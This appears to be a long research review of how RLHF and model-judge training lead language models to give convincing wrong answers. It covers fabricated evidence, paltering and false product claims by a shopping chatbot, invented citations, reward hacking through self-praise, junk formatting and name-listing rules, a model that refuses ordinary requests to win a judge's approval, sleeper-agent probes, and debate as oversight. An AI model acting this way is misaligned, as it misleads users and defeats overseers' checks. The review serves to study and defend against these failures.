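
| Set-up | Approval rate, change | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

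The paper's abstract gives increases in false positives of 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. Both figures are percentage-point differences, and the first comes from the task-specific set-up. In relative terms, both rates rose by around 60%.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, reports that accuracy in the general set-up fell slightly, by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, even though they had the story in front of them.

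The published figures allow a rough check on whether the evaluators had simply become more lenient. The approval rate and the error rate both count the wrong answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other removes them. With p for accuracy and t for the share of right answers accepted,

approval rate − error rate = pt − p(1 − t)

With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points and the evaluators' error rate by 15.6, so approval minus error fell by 9.6 points. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, evaluators accepted about 10 percentage points fewer of the right answers and far more of the wrong ones. Approval minus error barely changed for the programs and rose by only 2 points with the general reward. Leniency therefore explains little or none of the result.

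The error rate went up for most evaluators, not just a gullible few: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on the programs. The programming result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people. Less effort doesn't explain the increase. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories for both versions of the model. On programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

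Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. So the effect depends on what reinforcement learning rewards. The control is weaker evidence than it looks for the story questions, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. The arguments therefore stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure, which counted as rejection. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

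### What changed in the wrong answers

Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' reasons for their verdicts with the outputs. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and people noticed. For example, both versions wrongly answered that redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals would bring publishers more money. The earlier version gave some loose reasoning about subscriptions, while the later one gave what looked like quotations, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed with the later version and cited its statistics. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated, but even genuine figures about national economies would not show that publishers earn more.

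Evidence selected from a text to support a wrong answer can be harder to catch than invented evidence, because a reader who searches the text will find it. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but both versions of the model called them an alien race. The trained version quoted a passage in which the Belphins say they come from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted the quote as the evidence needed.

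The trained model also argued more consistently for its answers. In one example, the earlier version argued at length for option A before giving reasons for option B, its actual choice, and the evaluator noticed the contradiction. The trained version also chose B, which was wrong, but it defended B throughout and convinced its evaluator. The trained model's mistakes about cause and effect became subtler too.

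The clearest example among programs is a pair of wrong solutions to the same problem. The earlier program kept its main logic in a short, separate function called "check", where the error was easy to find. The later program had no such function, only nested loops and conditions. Its evaluator put more work into testing it, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier program passed 58.3%.

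Wrong programs from the trained model contained fewer helper functions and had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. They often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. They also had fewer of the faults that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets and has to give change from the notes already taken. The starting model's program referred to the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and the evaluator spotted this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed five tests.

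Much of this follows from the reward. A program that handled two easy inputs and little else earned the full reward, and evaluators who try easy inputs will accept it. The evaluators' tests did not appear in training but were of the same kind as those that did. The loss of readability is harder to explain, since the reward did not depend on readability.

### A probe that caught planted deception and missed this

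Errors that people cannot spot might still be detectable from the model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built a probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity instead of the model's output. They built it by comparing the model's activity when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered yes with its activity when the answer was no. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far the model's activity lies along it.

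The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by adding a small neural network and searching for the best settings, but it still did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

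A detector's success against planted deception is evidently a poor guide to whether it will catch errors that arise in other ways. But one probe's failure does not show that the model has no internal sign of its errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets such a result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. The two tasks do differ a lot. A sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour and a trigger that switches between them, so a probe can succeed by telling the modes apart. The programming model had no trigger and solved only about a third of its problems. It may often have had no internal sign that a program was wrong, in which case no probe could have found one.

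### Did the model learn to mislead?

The results from human evaluators show that training changed the model's outputs in ways that made wrong answers harder to catch. None of the experiments tested whether the model could tell when it was wrong and hid the fact, though the phrase "learn to mislead" in the paper's title can suggest this. The separate claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect has drawn the heaviest criticism.

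To build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reran the published code for the stories with the general reward. As in the original training, the proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained models each chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

The reason was in the code, which hid the story from the reward model and also cut the story given to the model in training to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened versions still contained enough to settle each question. It judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. The original model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two options would give. The model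 therefore mostly could not have known the answer, either before or after training. It was in effect arguing for a nearly random answer, and was trained to win approval from a reward model that could not check the facts.

The critics then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, rewrote the reward model's prompt, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had it reason before answering. With all four changes in place, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

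Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in that last run it disappeared while the information was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, and the researchers did not find out which. They also counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell, so they would miss a model that stayed at chance accuracy while its arguments grew more persuasive, or one that became more accurate while its remaining errors became harder to see. No human evaluator judged the repaired model's answers, so its false positive rate is unknown.

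The forum version of the critique, posted on 1 December 2025, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. The critique was later presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Wen and colleagues said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They described their models as "model organisms", systems built to show a problem so that others can study it. They said they had not prompted, trained or rewarded the models to deceive people, and that a reward that can be exploited does not make the result intentional. They argued that withholding the story imitated human raters who have no time to check a long text. They added that shortening inputs is common wherever computing power is limited, even if the largest laboratories can avoid it. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

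A table in the paper's appendix shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission or its consequences. The critics' objection that the paper never mentions these choices is therefore slightly too strong. They also point out that the human judges in the earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

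Wen and colleagues are right that a reward that doesn't depend on the truth differs from a reward for lying. But they presented their training as standard, and few developers who wanted correct answers would hide the relevant text from both the model and its grader. The story experiments are better evidence about what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth. The model became more convincing, and its arguments also persuaded people who had three minutes to consult the story. This is relevant to supervising work that nobody can check, although one important difference is that a very capable system might know the right answer.

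The programming result is less open to doubt. The training code cut off the problem description in about 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have favoured dense code and could account for some of the lost readability. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

They also don't doubt that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In one reply, it treated a user's apparent claim to be God as something very big. That kind of failure is easy to recognise in a transcript,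 so it shows the effect of optimising for approval but doesn't show that errors became harder to spot.

### A shopping assistant that knew the facts

In the story experiment, the model often lacked the information to answer correctly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Princeton, set up a simulated shop where the chatbot has the facts and the customer doesn't. The chatbot has a table of eight features for each of three products. The customer has to ask about the features, then buys one product or none and rates the service. The paper calls the training RLHF, but Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied the ratings, so it was RLAIF.

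They scored each purchase by what the customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As training went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution. None of the three products had one, but the trained chatbot said two did.

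In *Machine Bullshit*, published later in 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues measured how often the trained models made such claims. For each of 1,200 scenarios, they created three versions of the cheapest product: one with the feature the customer wanted, one without it, and one where the chatbot had no information about the feature. A language model then classified the chatbot's claims. The table shows how often a Llama-3-8B chatbot said the product had the feature.

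| What the chatbot's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Ignorance cannot explain the last row, because the correct answer was in the chatbot's input. To see whether the model had become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its internal beliefs. They estimated a belief by putting the question in multiple-choice form and reading off the probability that the model gave to each answer. Their Bullshit Index takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth:

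Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 0 for both an honest model and a consistent liar, since their claims depend on their beliefs, and 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it. Part of the rise may only reflect how often the trained model said yes, since a model that says yes to nearly everything while its beliefs vary will have a high index.

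They also had a language model look for four kinds of misleading language in the shop conversations. Paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8% with training. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Paltering also became the most damaging of the four. With the other three held constant, it was associated with a drop in the customer's score of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

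These labels are less reliable than the table of false claims. When people applied the same categories, they agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18). The language model matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time, but matching a majority is weak evidence when individuals disagree that much. The effect was also much weaker outside the shop scenario. The four kinds rose by about 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistants, and by about 4% to 10% on political questions.

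Unlike those of Wen and colleagues, these measurements show that the model made more false claims, not that each one had become harder to detect. The customers could not inspect the products, so even a crude lie would have worked.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

The remedy in *RLHS* is to ask for the rating later. When a conversation ends, a customer can judge it only by predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Suppose the customer thinks there is a probability q that a television has the required feature and would pay the lowest price for it. The expected score is then

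q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

If the chatbot's claims raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.8, although the television is the same. A rating given at that moment therefore rewards exaggeration. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues had a model simulate what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. With this change, satisfaction and actual benefit rose together during training.

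They tested the result on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the purchase, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
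| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows that people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was costing them money. The study compared chatbots trained on two different rewards but did not include the chatbot before either kind of training, so it cannot show how much training on immediate ratings made things worse for real customers.

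Hindsight works here because buyers soon learn whether the advice was true, and a table of features makes the outcome easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Rating an argument later would not help if its flaw never shows up in any outcome.

### Fake citations in later models

None of these studies repeats the before-and-after test with human evaluators on a current frontier model. The closest is Naboulsi's November 2026 study of invented references, which look as good as real ones unless the reader looks them up. Naboulsi tested 12 open models from three families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and versions from three later stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four different prompts,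 and Naboulsi checked their citations against databases and with a language model that could search the web.

Asking for citations lowered the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, but raised it from 34.2% to 73.7% in the further-trained models. Longer answers leave more room for references, so Naboulsi also asked for long answers without mentioning sources. Asking for citations still produced more fabrication than asking for length, by 28.4 percentage points in the main analysis and 12.6 in a more conservative one.

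Base models are hard to compare with trained models because they seldom cite anything. One gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so its fabrication rate was low partly because it usually didn't provide the citations requested. The timing is also evidence against approval as the main cause. Fabrication rose steeply in the first stage after the base model, when developers train it to imitate example answers. The later stages, which reward a model for preferred answers, added comparatively little.

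Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions whose real sources are obscure, where an invented source would be most useful, but it did not, even after he added three more models. He found that a simple preference model, trained only on surface features of citations, favoured the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A grader that counts references without checking them would therefore reward fabrication. Naboulsi's verdict on whether such a reward caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", since models that had only learned to follow instructions might also produce references whenever someone asks for them.

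## What models learn when another model does the grading

A grader that rewards unchecked references may itself be a language model, as in RLAIF. This judge sees the question and the model's answer, and sometimes also the correct answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for that question). Most of these experiments train the model with an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The judge normally stays fixed, so a model that finds an error in it can keep exploiting that error. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their verifier on a sneaky prover's solutions.

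The usual sign of trouble is that the judge's score keeps rising while true accuracy peaks and then falls. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* when they trained a Gemini model with a weaker one as the judge. These two measures don't show whether the model has learned to write nonsense or coherent reasoning that is wrong.

### A small judge that had the answers

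Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, received each solution with the correct answer and scored the solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

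| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Program checks the answer | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty for drifting | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model lost nearly all its original ability, even though the judge only had to compare its answer with the right one. The researchers saw outputs full of junk formatting, which earned high scores from the judge but would not have fooled a person.

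The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model also limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalised steep gradients, so that training maximised

average judge score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how sharply the average score changes when the model's weights change a little, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a score that depends on some oddity sits on a sharp peak and disappears if the text changes slightly, whereas a correct solution stays correct when reworded. The proof linking sharp peaks to reward errors covers a simplified setting, not language models.

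They acknowledge that the method could steer a model towards a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong, though they did not see this happen. Persuasive errors might well form such a region, since a judge that accepts a fallacy in one wording will probably accept it in others. The method's success against junk formatting is therefore weak evidence that it would prevent convincing mistakes.

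### Predicting which errors training will find

Trivial inputs that contain no solution have fooled many model judges. A judge may have a dozen such weaknesses, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would exploit first. For each pattern of worthless answer, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it could expect to earn per training step:

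exposure = N × p × f

The expected number of rewards a pattern earns per step is N × p × f, where N is the number of answers per step (256 in the paper's runs), p is the share of the untrained model's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false positive rate on those answers. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time would earn about five rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers would earn fewer than one, so the model should learn the first pattern.

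Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false positive rate alone predicted the first pattern in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure was right every time. However, exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

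A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was made from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer pushes the model with a strength of

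√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, a typical rate for the hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, a typical rate for the easy ones. When honest solutions are rare, a fake solution that the judge accepts is often the only answer in its group to receive any reward.

The test was somewhat artificial. The untrained model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. They also excluded answers containing real mathematical work, so they tested the formula only on nonsense. A model already makes plenty of coherent mistakes on hard problems, so researchers would not need to add those. If the same account applies to them, a kind of mistake will spread when the judge accepts it more often than the model's average answer.

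Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave the judge a weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B grading its answers against rubrics, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

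They measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers early in training. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
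| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the features most closely associated with good answers became common first. Rewarding good answers probably also made these features more frequent, which gave the model more chances to receive the bonus. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence, but the finding is relevant to convincing errors because confident wording and detailed evidence also tend to accompany good answers.

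Self-praise caused the most damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late outputs in the training logs. It located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six cases, perhaps because hacking is hard to detect from a single fluent answer.

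### Elaborate, empty and padded answers

A model can learn different ways to score well without solving the problem, depending on which model grades it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition, using rewards from models that score each step of a solution. Scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Training against a Skywork scorer produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against a Qwen scorer produced text that avoided errors by saying almost nothing.

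The way Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores may explain part of the difference. For Skywork, the reward was the score of the last step, so a long build-up didn't lower the reward if the ending scored well. For Qwen, the reward was the lowest score of any step. Adding a step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so the safest solution is a very short one. The problems were also far too hard for such a small model, so it was unlikely to earn the reward by solving them correctly.

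The best evidence of coherent answers getting worse comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to satisfy rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

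The judges made mistakes that a hurried human marker could easily make. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was roughly on topic but did not make the precise claim required.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics rewarded the wrong things. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding faults. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The three frontier models compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained in medicine with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's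 answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 and factual correctness had fallen by 0.85.

The same three models gave opposite verdicts depending on what Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to look for. The trained models' answers satisfied a checklist well, but a capable reader who could consider the whole answer usually noticed the decline. The researchers trained only one model per configuration, and their reference for quality was itself a panel of models.

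*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can score explanations exactly. Models with about four billion parameters explained why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra reasons. The score it gave ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features of the case when only three mattered. Such an explanation may look thorough, and a reader who doesn't know the policy can easily miss its faults.

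In the same experiment, a language model acting as judge did no harm, but it only identified which reasons an explanation cited, and the program worked out whether they mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure by testing each verifier on prepared explanations before training and doing a short trial run. The faulty verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time, and its scores tended to be too high. The amount of damage was harder to predict and varied between replications.

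### Rules that only list the examples

The problem persists when a program checks the answers but tests too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. To catch this, the researchers renamed every train and car and tested the answer again, because a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would fail.

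On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano took this shortcut 184 times, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort 59 times and GPT-5 once. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained this way also took no shortcuts. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier as the reward and the other with the renaming test. The first copy's scores before and after renaming separated around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, while the second copy's scores stayed together.

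Some shortcuts were written as proper rules. One from GPT-5 amounted to "a train goes east if it has this car, or that car", continuing through a list of individual cars. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the verifier also accepted undisguised lists, so the disguise brought no extra reward, and the model may simply have been following the requested format. A reader who skimmed the answer could still mistake it for a real rule.

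### Would a person accept these answers?

A stronger judge that took no part in a model's training can still fail as a check on that model, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models did well with them but increasingly badly with GPT-OSS-120B. When the judges reasoned first, the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose as well, which looked like real improvement.

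Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text endorsing the refusal, which it did consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B still accepted this trick as a grader after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, though a person who had asked for an essay would not have been fooled by a refusal.

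Fooling a model judge is therefore a poor stand-in for fooling a person, even when several judges from different companies agree, because models can share weaknesses that people don't have. It is a better stand-in when the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, as the two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did. Of these outputs, the medical and science answers are the most likely to mislead people, because they are fluent, relevant and full of claims that a reader would have to look up.

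Training conditions offer some guidance about whether to expect nonsense or coherent but faulty answers. Nonsense is most likely when the model can rarely succeed honestly and the judge gives one overall score that some oddity can raise. Coherent but faulty answers are more likely when the grader looks for particular content that the model can easily supply, and doesn't check whether all of it is true or relevant. Stronger judges with specific criteria may therefore remove the nonsense and leave the errors that are harder to see. Rubrics don't guarantee protection even against nonsense, since the judges that Liu and colleagues trained to score without reasoning remained easy to exploit when they had rubrics.

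A model judge can also underestimate how likely wrong answers are to mislead people. The frontier models that marked down the longer medical answers could recognise false claims that a patient might believe. None of these experiments measured how often people accepted the wrong answers, so the human false positive rate could be higher or lower than the judge's.

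## Persuasive advocates for wrong answers, alone and against an opponent

Researchers can assign a model a wrong answer to argue for and count how often it convinces a judge, rather than wait for training to produce convincing errors. They can also make the model more persuasive without changing its weights, either by rewriting its instructions or by using best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N versions of each argument and another model, standing in for the judge, picks the most convincing one.

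These experiments also test the assumption behind debate, which is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an advocate for a wrong answer should do much worse once an equally able opponent can reply.

### From human debaters to models

The earliest tests used people as both debaters and judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two in 2022 on the QuALITY stories, one with a single turn per debater and one with two. According to a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

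Michael and colleagues had more success a year later, with strong human debaters who could read the story and judges who could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper on people questioning a single model, attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

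### A story the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debates between models to work. They used hard QuALITY questions with two possible answers, and kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The debaters and consultants could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw only what they wrote over three rounds. To keep the total length the same, a consultant could write up to 300 words a round and each debater up to 150.

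Advocates could quote from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations. An advocate could therefore gain little by inventing a quotation, but it could still quote selectively.

In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. A copy of the model without access to the story read each version next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserted that its own answer was better. The judge received the version that made this copy most confident in the advocate's answer. The selection did not use the correct answers, so it favored convincing arguments whether or not they were true.

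For the human tests, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the final test, those 21 made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| What the judge had to go on | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

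The model judge reached 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy it lost by not reading the story. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference. People were more often right when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence in debates without questioning, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of those. In a 2026 experiment with 507 human judges, Carro and colleagues also found that debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not.

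Khan and colleagues then reviewed every case in which a person had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that supported their case and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Asking for contrary evidence doesn't help much, because a consultant with the right answer may truthfully say there is none, and the judge can't tell that reply from a dishonest one.

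In a debate, the debater with the right answer has read the story and has a reason to quote the missing passage, but it didn't in most of the debates that people misjudged. It often lost because it argued poorly, choosing its quotations badly in 67% of these debates and not properly answering its opponent in 26%.

### Why better consultants made the judge worse

When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate. When they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate.

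The consultancy result follows from some simple arithmetic. As before, let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the false positive rate. A consultant in these experiments is wrong exactly half the time, so

approval rate = (t + f) / 2

judge's accuracy = (1 + t − f) / 2

Best-of-N selection raises the approval rate, but it can do so by making the judge approve more right answers or more wrong ones, and accuracy falls if approval of wrong answers rises by more. A judge who always agrees, for example, gives an approval rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. They suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve at defending wrong answers.

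Their model judge may have been close to that extreme. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael discussed what appears to be this experiment and said that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that figure applies to the consultants in the table, whose judge was 54% accurate, the judge accepted about 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Michael saw this as a problem with the comparison, since almost any method would look good compared with one whose judge was that gullible.

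A debate between two fixed answers, one of them right, limits the damage from a gullible judge, because the judge has to reject one side even if both are convincing. When two copies of a model debate, best-of-N selection strengthens both, so its effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more.

### Measuring the advantage of the right answer

To measure this, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They rated them with the Elo system used in chess, giving each debater one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. If these ratings are R and W, the chance that the debater with the right answer wins is

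1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − W)/400))

If the correct side has a 100-point advantage, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, that side's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point advantage gives 76%, which is also the model judge's accuracy in the main debates.

The judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the two sides' ratings. If better arguments add 100 points to both sides, accuracy stays the same, but if they add 150 points to the right side and 50 to the wrong side, the right side's advantage grows by 100. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and that judges were more accurate when copies of these debaters faced each other. Accuracy trended upward with persuasiveness for three different model judges.

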